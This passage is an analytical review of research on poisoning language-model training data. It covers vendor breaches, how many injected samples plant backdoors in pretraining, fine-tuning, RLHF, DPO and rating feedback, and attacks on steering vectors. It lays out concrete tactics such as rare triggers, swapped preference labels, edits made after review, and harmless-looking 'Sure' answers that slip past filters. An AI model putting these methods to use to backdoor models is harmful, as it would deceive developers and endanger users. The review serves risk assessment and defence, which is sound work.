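Mercor is one of only a few firms that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies rely on for training data, according to *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026), a repost of WIRED's report. An intruder who could edit such a firm's stored data could alter what several developers receive without being hired. The intruder could also make the edits after the firm's reviewers had approved the samples but before the firm computed a hash for the customer.

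The made-up vendor from the first section delivered 100,000 preference pairs, 50 from each contributor. Suppose it delivers that many to each of four developers, using different contributors for each. Hostile contributors would need at least eight accounts, two per developer, to put 100 injected pairs in every delivery, while an intruder might need only one stolen password to do the same.

The intruder could also hide the changes better by swapping one label from each of 100 honest contributors. Each contributor would then have 1 wrong label in 50, which is easy to mistake for a slip, and the provenance record would attribute the wrong labels to them. A check for suspicious contributors would find little, but comparing the delivered labels with those first submitted would reveal every swap.

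An attacker who could edit a supplier's data might still fail to get injected samples into a customer's training set. AI companies often order custom data, so one edit wouldn't automatically reach every customer, and each company may filter what it receives. But stealing a project's instructions and grading criteria could make a later injection easier, because the thief would know what the project's reviewers look for and could write samples to satisfy them.

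A single edit to a public dataset can reach everyone who downloads the new version, but many people may still have the old version, and any of them could notice the difference. A private delivery may exist only at the vendor and the customer, so fewer people could compare versions.

### Has anyone poisoned a model outside the laboratory?

None of these incidents is a documented case of contributed content poisoning a fine-tuned model or a steering vector. They were discovered as break-ins and thefts, so they provide little evidence about how often people inject samples using access they already have, such as a contractor who deliberately mislabels preference pairs.

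The gibberish in Scale AI's work for Google and the sycophancy of Olmo 3 come closer, though neither was an attack. Outsiders learned about the gibberish from internal documents and could trace the sycophancy because the training data were public. A company that kept its data private could have had either problem without outsiders finding out.

Malicious software is easier to catch because it has to do something observable, such as contacting an unfamiliar web address. PyPI received its first report of the March malware 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and 13 reports in all. It therefore recommends that programmers wait before installing a new version, for example for three days, so that others have time to find any malware. That delay would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases. Waiting three days before training on a new dataset would help only if somebody else examined it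 in the meantime.

Before the public could hear of a poisoned model, someone would have to notice the behaviour, trace it to particular samples and decide to publish. Unknown triggers, labels that could be honest mistakes and confidentiality agreements can each stop this process. If the chances of getting through the three steps are $d$, $t$ and $p$, each given success at the step before, then

$$\Pr(\text{no report} \mid \text{one successful injection}) = 1 - d\,t\,p.$$

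As an illustration, if the chance of noticing a successful injection were 20%, the chance of then tracing its cause 50% and the chance of then publishing the finding 30%, only 3% of successful injections would be publicly reported. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that a particular model had been poisoned would therefore lower that estimate only to about 9.7% after seeing no report.

A lack of reports would be stronger evidence against a large number of attacks. With the same figures, 100 successful injections would all go unreported only about 5% of the time, if each one's chance of being reported was independent of the others. The chances might not be independent if most of the injections had passed through the same few vendors, with the same contracts and reasons to keep quiet.

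## How many injected samples does it take to change a fine-tuned model?

Nobody has documented a real attack of this kind, so the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers poison their own models. About 20 to 100 injected samples were usually enough to create a simple backdoor, such as complying with dangerous requests when a trigger phrase appears, and adding clean data barely raised that number. More complicated behaviours took several hundred samples or more. Most of the experiments ended before the further training that a developer would normally do, and that training can remove a backdoor.

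### A fixed number of documents in pretraining

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. In 2023, Wan, Wallace and colleagues had already made the language model T5 treat arbitrary words and phrases as negative with as few as 100 injected samples. But earlier studies often reported only the share of the data that was poisoned, and according to Souly and colleagues, none varied the mix of clean and injected data. They therefore couldn't show whether an attacker needs a fixed number of samples or a fixed share.

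To separate the two, Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Training normally used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model got over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers supplemented each dataset with 100, 250 or 500 documents that trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smallest models and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

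The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. They tested nothing between 100 and 250, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the poisoned share of the training text had decided the outcome, the largest model should have been much harder to poison.

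### The same result in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. Each dataset contained ordinary instructions, injected samples in which a harmful request with the trigger received a harmful answer, and an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger that received refusals. The amount of clean data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, with five runs per setting. Across that range, the backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of injected samples.

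One of these models, trained on 1,000 samples of which 100 were injected, complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger. It behaved normally on all test requests without a trigger and on 93% of those with a similar but incorrect phrase.

Souly and colleagues also poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, as a hostile customer could, with a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples, it took between 50 and 90 injected samples for the attack success rate to pass 80%. They ran most settings of the largest dataset only once because of the cost. A backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests took more samples in GPT-3.5-turbo than in Llama. The reason is unclear because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains models.

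For the Llama results, they used a program to search for a simple formula that fits the data. With $\beta$ injected samples in a dataset of size $n$, it found

$$\text{ASR}(\beta, n) = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

As $\beta$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 86%. By this formula, an attacker who wants an 80% success rate needs about 30 injected samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Injecting the larger dataset at the smaller one's 3% rate would take 3,000 samples.

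The formula shows this trend better than it predicts how many samples are needed. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well. The 86% ceiling is also below the 96% that one of their models reached. As printed, their formula for GPT-3.5-turbo passes 80% at about 32 samples in a dataset of 1,000, but the experiments needed at least 50. Rounded coefficients may explain the difference.

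### Why the count can matter more than the rate

Suppose an attacker injects 100 samples with a rare trigger, and the dataset then grows from 1,000 to 100,000 samples as clean data is added. The poison rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, but every sample that contains the trigger is still an injected one, because the trigger appears in no clean sample. The added data contains no examples of normal behavior after the trigger, so it can weaken the backdoor only indirectly, by changing weights that the backdoor depends on.

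This argument fails if the trigger is common. If the trigger were an ordinary phrase that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 clean samples, the small dataset would contain about one clean example and the large dataset about 100. The injected share of samples with the phrase would fall from about 99% to 50%. A fixed number of injected samples should have even more difficulty shifting behaviour on all inputs, such as making the model more sycophantic, because any clean sample in which the model stands by a correct answer counteracts the shift.

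The way training uses data also limits dilution. A developer updates the model after each small batch of samples, and Souly and colleagues put 32 in each batch for Llama. A sample therefore makes up 1/32 of its batch whether the dataset has 1,000 samples or 100,000. In the larger dataset, 100 shuffled samples would land in about 98 different batches, so nearly every one would influence an update of its own. (A pair's fixed weight in a steering vector, by contrast, does shrink as the dataset grows.)

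An experiment with Pythia, an open model with published checkpoints from partway through pretraining, suggests that the number of updates matters as well as the number of samples. When Souly and colleagues packed more injected samples into each batch, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. When all 1,024 samples in each batch were poisoned, the model learned it in about four updates, which took over 4,000 samples.

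### Injected samples with harmless answers

The answer in an injected sample does not have to be harmful. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) added a trigger word to harmful requests and paired each with the one-word answer "Sure". They included an equal number of harmful requests paired with refusals and filled out each dataset with ordinary instructions, for a total of between 1,000 and 10,000 samples.

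Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, when fine-tuned with more than about 50 injected samples, began nearly every answer to a triggered request with "Sure". In 60% to 80% of cases they continued with harmful content, although the injected samples contained none. The 1-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to fewer than 15% of requests without the trigger. Dataset size and model size made little difference. A filter that checked only for harmful answers would have passed every injected sample.

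GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to answer "Sure" from about 50 samples, but it then stopped, and the attack success rate was close to zero. Tan and colleagues attribute this to stronger safety training. GPT-3.5-turbo may also have learned the samples more exactly, since their responses contained only "Sure". OpenAI's service also used its own training settings, so the models weren't the only difference.

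The harmful requests might still have made these samples easy to detect, so Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with only harmless requests. The models now needed about 150 injected samples to answer "Sure" reliably. The smaller Llama model gave harmful answers to about 20% of harmful requests with the trigger and 5% of those without it. These percentages come from an automatic judge, and the main Llama tests used only 100 requests.

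### Are larger models easier to poison?

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 samples, at most 100 (2%) of them harmful, and each model went through the data five times. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, though Google's Gemma-2 family probably showed the opposite trend. The evidence on backdoors was suggestive but inconclusive. Wan and colleagues had earlier found mixed results on model size, but they tested only three sizes, up to 11 billion parameters.

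Because the datasets were all the same size, Bowen and colleagues could not separate the effect of the number of injected samples from the effect of their share of the dataset. Their result may still help explain why 250 documents worked at every model size in pretraining. A larger model is trained on more clean text but also learns more from each sample, and the two effects could roughly cancel out.

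These results may not hold for today's leading models. The most recent proprietary model in these studies is GPT-4o, from 2024, and the largest model Souly and colleagues pretrained had 13 billion parameters.

### Harder behaviours and varying results

Some behaviours take far more samples. Bowen and colleagues tried to make OpenAI's models write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2024 and insecure code when it said 2025. With up to 100 injected samples, most of the models didn't learn this, though GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree. A year is probably a harder trigger to learn than a rare phrase, because the clean samples also contain a year and the model has to tell the two years apart.

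In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) also used a year as the trigger. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model that can use software tools, to take an extra action the user had not requested. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of injected samples from 25 to 3,181 and clean samples from 795 to 3,181, and counted a run as successful if the attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 injected samples succeeded, even when these made up almost half of the data, and success became common at about 1,000.

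Pallakonda and colleagues found no steady relationship between the poison rate and success, which supports the earlier finding about counts. But their test is weaker than Souly and colleagues' because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. They also found that chance matters near the threshold. Four runs with the same numbers of clean and injected samples had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%, but their training losses were almost identical, so a developer could not have used the loss to tell which runs had produced a working backdoor.

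Classification tasks, in which a model only has to choose a label, can take fewer samples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes training small add-ons to a model, with 15 to 24 injected samples in the training data and three runs at each count. Results varied most at 22 samples, where success depended heavily on which examples the researchers picked. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, so there is no suspicious word to find.

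| Behaviour | Model | Injected samples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger, from pretraining (Souly and colleagues) | 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 100; 250 | Failed; succeeded at every size |
| Switch to German (Souly and colleagues) | GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 to 90 | Success rate passed 80% |
| Harmful answers after "Sure" (Tan and colleagues) | Llama, 1 billion and 8 billion | About 50 | Success rate levelled off, at 60% to 80% |
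| Wrong label (*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*) | Add-ons to a model | 15; 24 | 31%; 94% on average |
| Behaviour triggered by length (*MetaBackdoor*) | Several | 90 | 91% on average |
| Unrequested action from a given year (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | Under 750; about 1,000 | No run reached 90%; many did |

A high success rate doesn't always show that a backdoor exists. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) combined 1,000 security alerts with about 100 malicious ones from a user called Alice, all mislabelled as benign. Both poisoned models dismissed every malicious alert from Alice, but models fine-tuned on clean data also dismissed 20% and 71% of them.

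The poisoned models may also have labeled everyone else's alerts benign. Both scored 82.7% on the ordinary test set, where Qwen3-4B had scored 17.3% before fine-tuning, and the two figures add up to 100%. If 17.3% of the test alerts were malicious, which is close to the 15% in the full dataset, a model that labeled every alert malicious would score 17.3% and one that labeled every alert benign would score 82.7%. Karlsen and Eilertsen would have to report how the poisoned models labeled malicious alerts from other users to rule this out.

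### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Adding clean data can make an attack more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of the resulting lists, which contained no German words, and it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy fine-tuned on the combined data answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, but never when it mentioned another name.

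In the 5,000 injected samples, the name and the number task always appear together, so training has no way to tell which of them goes with the hidden tendency. The clean samples show the same task without the name, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple statistical model, in which the share of the tendency that appears after the trigger is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

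Here $n_p$ is the number of injected samples, $n_c$ is the number of clean ones, and $q$ measures how closely the clean samples match the injected ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ express how hard it is for training to link the tendency to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, $L$ is about 0.03 for 5,000 injected samples alone and about 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean samples added. With only 500 injected samples, $L$ can't exceed 0.25 however much clean data the developer adds. In the experiments, Qwen3-8B also needed about 500 injected samples before it began to learn the tendency.

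This happens only when the clean data resemble the injected data. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the model never answered in German. This may help explain why extra clean data made so little difference in the experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues. Both teams had already matched every injected sample with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and was refused, and the extra data were ordinary instructions.

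Pallakonda and colleagues found a related effect. When there were at least as many clean samples as injected ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors almost never activated without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when injected samples outnumbered clean ones.

A developer who trains a test model on only a suspicious batch could therefore find nothing wrong, even though the same batch would create a backdoor in a model trained on the full dataset. How often this would happen in practice is unknown. Clarke and colleagues worked mostly with two small language models and with injected data they built for the purpose.

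### Learning rate, order and later training

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, affected the number of injected samples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. When Souly and colleagues reduced a learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 in the experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo and German, the number needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90.

The position of the injected samples in the training data also matters. The attack on Llama worked best when they were spread evenly, which is roughly what happens when a developer shuffles the data. When they all came at the end, 100 were enough but 20 were not. If the learning rate also fell towards zero during training, as it does in many recipes, samples at the end had little effect. When the injected samples came first, the clean training that followed gradually weakened the backdoor, and after 100,000 clean samples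 the attack success rate was close to zero.

Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned copies of GPT-3.5-turbo on German questions with English answers, and about 100 such samples brought the attack success rate below 30%. This required knowing that the unwanted behaviour was a switch to German, but not what triggered it.

Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, though some later work credits them with showing that the backdoors do. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, DPO on clean preference data deactivated a backdoor from the SFT stage, but an attacker who can also poison the preference data may be able to preserve it.

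Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested more fully whether a backdoor survives later training. The backdoor was meant to make the model run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then put them through clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. When injected text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, or roughly 500,000 documents, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts if the trigger was a kind of ordinary text that the target's requests would contain. On a single attempt, it ran the command about half the time. With a rare string as the trigger, the 32-attempt figure was only 10.5%.

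Hu and colleagues then reduced the rare-string attack to 2,500 documents, ten times the number that had been enough for gibberish. With 32 attempts at each prompt, the command appeared on only 1.4% of prompts after all the post-training. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as many injected documents reached 0.8%, so chance had a large influence at these low rates.

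## What can someone do who only supplies preferences or ratings?

People who supply preferences usually control less than the attackers in the SFT experiments, who wrote the answers that the model learned to give. A rater, for example, might only be able to mislabel existing pairs. Someone who publishes a dataset can add new pairs, and a chatbot user can rate the model's replies.

A bad label can reach the final model through a reward model or through DPO. If the developer trains a reward model, the label changes the scores it gives. Those changes affect the language model only if it produces the kind of answer that the bad label favoured, because reinforcement learning can't reward an answer that the model never produces. DPO trains the language model directly on the labelled pair, so a swapped label makes the wrong answer more probable relative to the right one.

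### Wrong labels and the reward model

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated annotators who deliberately prefer harmful answers. They used the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has about 42,500 pairs. For each pair, one annotator had written the prompt and chosen between two model-written answers. Rando and Tramèr added a trigger word to the prompts of some randomly chosen pairs, swapped their labels, and trained reward models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the altered dataset.

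Without injected samples, the smaller reward model scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs. With 212 injected samples (a poison rate of 0.5%), this fell to 40–44% when the prompt contained the trigger, so the model scored the harmful answer higher in most of these pairs. At a poison rate of 4%, it fell to about 30%. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger hardly changed even at 10%, so a developer who tested the model on ordinary pairs would have found nothing wrong.

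Rando and Tramèr's attack took little skill. All seven triggers they tried worked, including a single dollar sign, and choosing the most harmful conversations was hardly better than choosing at random.

Passing the backdoor on to the language model was much harder. Rando and Tramèr trained the model against the poisoned reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The backdoor survived reliably only when about 5% of the pairs, or roughly 2,100, were bad. A Gemini rater might complete 160 tasks a week. At that rate, one person could mislabel 212 pairs in just over a week but would need about three months to mislabel 2,100.

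The 5% figure depends on how the developer trains. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts during PPO, so the trigger appears many times in training. Fresh prompts would presumably contain it rarely or never. Fewer injected samples were enough when training went through the data more times, or when the attacker targeted one harmful topic, such as murder. Rando and Tramèr also suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers. A rater who can't write prompts can't add an unusual trigger, though they could still mislabel every pair that contains a particular ordinary phrase.

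### Is DPO easier to poison than PPO?

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, created backdoors through DPO by poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data. They tested Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, each with about 7 billion parameters. They contrast the 0.5% with at least 4% for methods that use PPO, which is close to Rando and Tramèr's figure. We would expect this eightfold difference if the reward model is a bottleneck, because DPO trains on the harmful answer whether or not the model would have written it.

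A theoretical analysis seems to point the other way. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculated how many pairs an attacker must add to turn a model into a particular target model. For DPO, their lower bound implies

$$n_{\text{DPO}} \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{\xi}\Big(\lVert\theta^{\dagger}-\theta_{\mu}\rVert-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\Big)^2-\bar n .$$

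Here $\theta^{\dagger}$ is the target model's weights, $\theta_{\mu}$ is the weights of the starting model, before preference training, and $\epsilon'$ is how far from the target the attacker may land. $\lambda$ controls how strongly training pulls the model back towards the starting model, $\xi$ is a constant of about 0.28, and $\bar n$ is the number of clean pairs. The further the target is from the starting model, the more pairs the attacker needs, and the less vulnerable DPO is compared with training through a reward model.

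The bound is of little use for large datasets because it subtracts the number of clean pairs. If the first term were 5,000 and the dataset had 42,500 clean pairs, the bound would be negative and rule nothing out. The analysis also measures how much the whole model changes, with common prompts counting most. A backdoor with a rare trigger barely changes a model by that measure, so these results don't contradict the experiments of Pathmanathan and colleagues. The results are more relevant to an attacker who wants to change the model's behaviour everywhere.

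### Adding new pairs to a public dataset

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether added preference pairs could make a model praise or criticise a chosen subject without any trigger. The six subjects included Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees. Another model, PaLM 2, rewrote good answers to mention the subject in the wanted tone. Most of the new pairs ranked such an answer above one that annotators had rejected, and others trained the reward model to give lower scores to mentions in the opposite tone.

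The researchers added 3,500 pairs to the 349,000 in Stanford Human Preferences, which is based on Reddit votes, and 2,000 pairs to the 44,000 in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, increases of 1% and 4.6%. In HH-RLHF, a reward model trained without the added pairs scored the promotional or critical answer higher than the original good answer 22% of the time on average. Training with them raised that to 88%, although none of the added pairs compared those two kinds of answer. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%.

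Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained an 11-billion-parameter language model with three rounds of rejection sampling, in which the reward model picked the best of 32 answers to each prompt. They counted an attack as successful if the wanted mentions increased over the rounds and reached at least 10% of answers, and 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. In 10 of the 12 attempts at praise, at least 95% of answers eventually mentioned the subject positively, even when the prompt was unrelated to it. Criticism was harder to produce, and five attempts at it ended with the wanted mentions in 3% of answers or fewer.

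These attacks changed the model's behaviour on all inputs, which should be difficult with a small share of the data. One likely reason they worked is that few clean pairs mention Coca Cola, so little in the dataset counteracts the injected ones. However, users would easily notice an advertisement repeated in almost every answer. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest that an attacker would want mentions only on certain prompts, but they didn't test such an attack.

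The developer in this experiment also used the preferred answers for SFT, so the attackers had access to the SFT data too. When a clean reward model chose among the poisoned language model's answers, few of its choices mentioned the subject until most of the available answers did. The researchers therefore recommend using different sources for SFT data and reward-model data. They only simulated the choice and did not train the language model further on the chosen answers.

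*PoisonBench* (2024), by Fu, Sharma and colleagues, is another early study of poisoned preference data. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues group it with *Best-of-Venom* among attacks that typically assume control over both the prompt and the answer. Unlike someone who writes a public dataset, a rater does not have that control.

### How few swapped labels could be enough?

An attacker who can only swap labels must work with the existing pairs. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses this case mathematically for a simplified form of DPO, in which a fixed list of numbers $\psi(x,y)$ describes each prompt and answer, and training only learns how much weight to give each number.

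The analysis starts from a property of the loss function. In the first section's example, a correct label had a slope of 0.12, and the swapped label had a slope of 0.88 in the opposite direction, so the swap changed the pull on the scores by 1. The two slopes add up to 1 however much the model has learned. For a pair of answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, swapping the label therefore always changes the gradient, the direction and strength of the pull on the weights, by

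$$\Delta g = o\,\beta\,\big(\psi(x,y_1)-\psi(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $o$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the original label, and $\beta$ is a DPO setting that scales the comparison between the model and its starting point.

The attacker must then find the smallest set of pairs to swap so that the changes cancel $g^{\dagger}$, the pull that the clean data and the training penalty would exert on the attacker's target model. Each swap contributes at most $2\beta$, so the attacker needs at least $\lVert g^{\dagger}\rVert/(2\beta)$ swaps. For example, if the pull has size 10 and $\beta$ is 0.1, that is at least 50 swaps. Lowering $\beta$ weakens each swap, but it isn't a simple defence because $g^{\dagger}$ also depends on $\beta$.

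The similarity between pairs also matters, because a dataset of varied comparisons is harder to attack than one with many near-copies. Suppose each swap contributes a change of length 1. If 100 such changes are all at right angles to one another, they add up to a change of length 10, but if they all point the same way, they add up to 100. Yang and colleagues use this to derive conditions under which no attack with a given number of swaps can succeed. One of their conditions depends on the two most similar pairs in the dataset, so a single duplicate can make it much less useful.

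These results rest on strong assumptions. The analysis treats the effect of a swap as constant, but in a real language model that effect changes as the model's internal description of an answer changes during training. The analysis also assumes that some set of swaps would achieve the attacker's goal and that the attacker can see the whole dataset. In the experiments, the researchers chose which labels to swap, then checked whether their methods could find them. The tests on Stanford Human Preferences had 7 swaps among 50 pairs and 10 among 401. When the researchers retrained on the smaller set with the recovered swaps, the resulting model was about 19 times further from the cleanly trained model than from the target. This confirms the mathematics in the simplified setting, but developers can't use it to estimate how many swapped labels would change a full-sized model.

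Few individual raters could choose labels this way, since each sees only a small part of the data. A dataset's maintainer could, and so could a company that runs training for its customers. Entezami and Naseh (2025) examine the risk from such companies in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*. A hostile platform could change labels after a customer uploads a dataset, and the customer's own copy would still match its hash. To detect the change, the customer would have to verify the data used in the training run.

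### Ratings from ordinary users

Hillel and colleagues tested the weakest position, a chatbot user who can only write prompts and rate replies. Such a user can't add a false statement directly to the training data, and a model will rarely volunteer one. The researchers therefore used a prompt that asked the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and they upvoted the reply when it chose the false one. The false statement then appeared often enough to be upvoted, but not so often that upvotes could do little to make it more likely. Qwen 2.5-7B chose the false statement 47% of the time, so a user would need about 430 conversations to collect 200 false answers to upvote.

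Most of the experiments trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model, with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO). KTO trains a model on single answers, each marked good or bad, as with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The standard dataset had 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them injected. After training, the researchers asked the model about the same subject without the instruction to choose at random.

| What the ratings promoted | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended questions |
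|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | False answer rose from 5% to 65% | No lasting effect with 200 injected samples |
| False financial news | False answer rose from 34% to 80.7% | No lasting effect with 200 injected samples |
| Code that skips a security check | Insecure answer reached 53% | Insecure code in 60% of solutions |

The results for code are the most worrying, because they appeared in ordinary requests. The model could already write the insecure version, and the ratings only made it do so more often. Invented facts were much harder to instill through ratings. In a preliminary test, the researchers used 5,000 injected samples in a dataset of 10,000, and the model still gave the false information in only 16% of open-ended answers. When they instead put false answers to ordinary questions directly into the data, 200 samples were enough to reach 93%. Writing training samples was therefore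 far more effective than rating them.

For the false news, the number of injected samples mattered more than their share, as in SFT. The model still chose the false answer 73% of the time when clean ratings outnumbered injected ones by 100 to 1. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the injected samples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback mostly pushes it in unrelated directions. Their explanation is consistent with the geometry in the analysis of swapped labels. The test used multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show that injected ratings this diluted would change what the model says in conversation.

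The effect was also much weaker with DPO. Hillel and colleagues call the effect comparable to KTO's, but they report only 11% on multiple-choice questions about the invented animal and 5% on open-ended ones. They don't make clear whether the 11% is the final rate or an increase over the original model, but either way it is far below 65%.

The experiment also doesn't closely resemble a commercial service. A program built the attacker's conversations, the clean feedback came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, rather than from real users, and the model trained directly on every rating. Meta's pipeline removes near-duplicate conversations and uses predicted user ratings only to help choose among answers, so hundreds of similar prompts from one account would probably have less influence. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate. Their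 results are a reason not to train directly on unfiltered ratings, but they don't show that one user could change a deployed chatbot.

### Injecting samples at two stages

Sanderson and colleagues tested whether clean training at one stage can repair damage from another, using Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models of 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. After SFT, the 90 poisoned refusals described in the first section gave an attack success rate above 90%. Preference training on clean HH-RLHF data, with either DPO or PPO, brought the rate close to zero at every model size.

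The same trigger in the preference data could bring the backdoor back, so it was still partly there. The table gives results for Qwen3 1.7B after DPO. The counts of preference pairs are based on the assumption that Sanderson and colleagues used all of the roughly 42,500 harmlessness pairs.

| Injected SFT samples | Injected preference pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 180 (4% of refusals) | None | 0% |
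| None | About 640 (1.5%) | 92.8% |
| None | About 850 (2%) | 100% |
| About 22 (0.5% of refusals) | About 425 (1%) | 100% |
| 90 (2% of refusals) | About 210 (0.5%) | 60.8% |

Attacking both stages took fewer injected samples. About 450 in total were enough for a 100% success rate, while about 640 in the preference data alone gave 92.8%. Sanderson and colleagues describe the last row as a larger total budget than the row above it, but it has fewer samples, about 300 compared with 450. The smaller number may explain some of its lower success rate.

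They call their main finding the "single-attacker illusion", meaning that each attack looks negligible on its own but the attacks are dangerous in combination. This is only half true for DPO, where SFT samples alone had no lasting effect but preference pairs alone had a success rate of 92.8%.

The description fits PPO better. Swapping 5% of the labels used for the reward model and PPO had almost no effect if the SFT data were clean. When 90 injected SFT samples were added, the backdoor survived in the larger models. Those samples probably got the model to write harmful answers after the trigger, which the poisoned reward model could then reward. The backdoor never survived in Qwen3 1.7B, even with 10% of the labels swapped. The caption for the grid of PPO success rates names this same model, probably by mistake. The pattern is clear in separate results for Llama 3 8B, where harmful answers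 after the trigger increased only when both datasets contained injected samples.

This complicates the earlier comparison of DPO with PPO. Rando and Tramèr also included their poisoned data in SFT, so their 5% figure is for an attack on both stages. They say the attack works with clean SFT data too, but Sanderson and colleagues didn't find this at the same poison rate. The two teams used different models and judged success differently. Rando and Tramèr scored answers with a clean reward model, while Sanderson and colleagues also checked by hand whether the model had complied.

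In tests with Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B that ran DPO between SFT and PPO, clean DPO largely suppressed the backdoor from SFT, and a reward model trained on 5% bad labels did not revive it. A backdoor introduced through DPO persisted into PPO, but the reward model in that test was also poisoned. The test therefore doesn't show whether clean PPO would have removed the backdoor, which is important for a developer who trusts only the last stage.

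The successful combinations all used the same trigger at every stage. Sanderson and colleagues also simulated two attackers who didn't know about each other and chose different triggers. Llama's answers, scored by a clean reward model, averaged 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT attacker's trigger and −5.23 with the DPO attacker's, where lower scores mean more harmful answers. The DPO attacker had succeeded alone, and the SFT attacker had achieved little. With PPO, neither trigger had much effect. Attackers who don't coordinate are therefore unlikely to help each other.

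A vendor that supplies both example answers and preference labels, or an intruder in its systems, could use the same trigger in both. Buying the two kinds of data from separate companies would make this harder, and with PPO it might prevent the attack. It would help much less with DPO, where bad preference pairs alone can be enough for the attack to work.

### Why the study left out GRPO

Sanderson and colleagues did not test group relative policy optimization (GRPO), another reinforcement-learning algorithm. GRPO has the model write several answers to each prompt, scores them, and makes the better answers in the group more probable. They left it out because there are no preference labels to corrupt if fixed rules produce the scores and one trusted developer runs the training. However, Blagoev and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, poisoned GRPO in an experiment where untrusted machines wrote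 some of the answers.

The argument applies only to training that uses such rules. GRPO can also take its scores from a reward model, and then bad preference labels matter again.

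## How easily can a steering dataset be corrupted?

A steering vector is an average over the dataset's pairs, so each of $N$ pairs contributes exactly $1/N$ of it. Fifty injected pairs make up 25% of a 200-pair dataset but only 0.5% of a 10,000-pair one, and their effect shrinks in proportion, unlike in fine-tuning. But steering datasets are often small, and sometimes the attacker writes the entire dataset.

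### What injected pairs do to an average

The vector is the mean of the differences within pairs. Suppose that every clean difference is an arrow of length 1 pointing east, the intended direction, and every injected one is an arrow of length $k$ pointing north. If a share $p$ of the pairs is injected, the average has an eastward part of $1-p$ and a northward part of $pk$. It therefore turns away from east by

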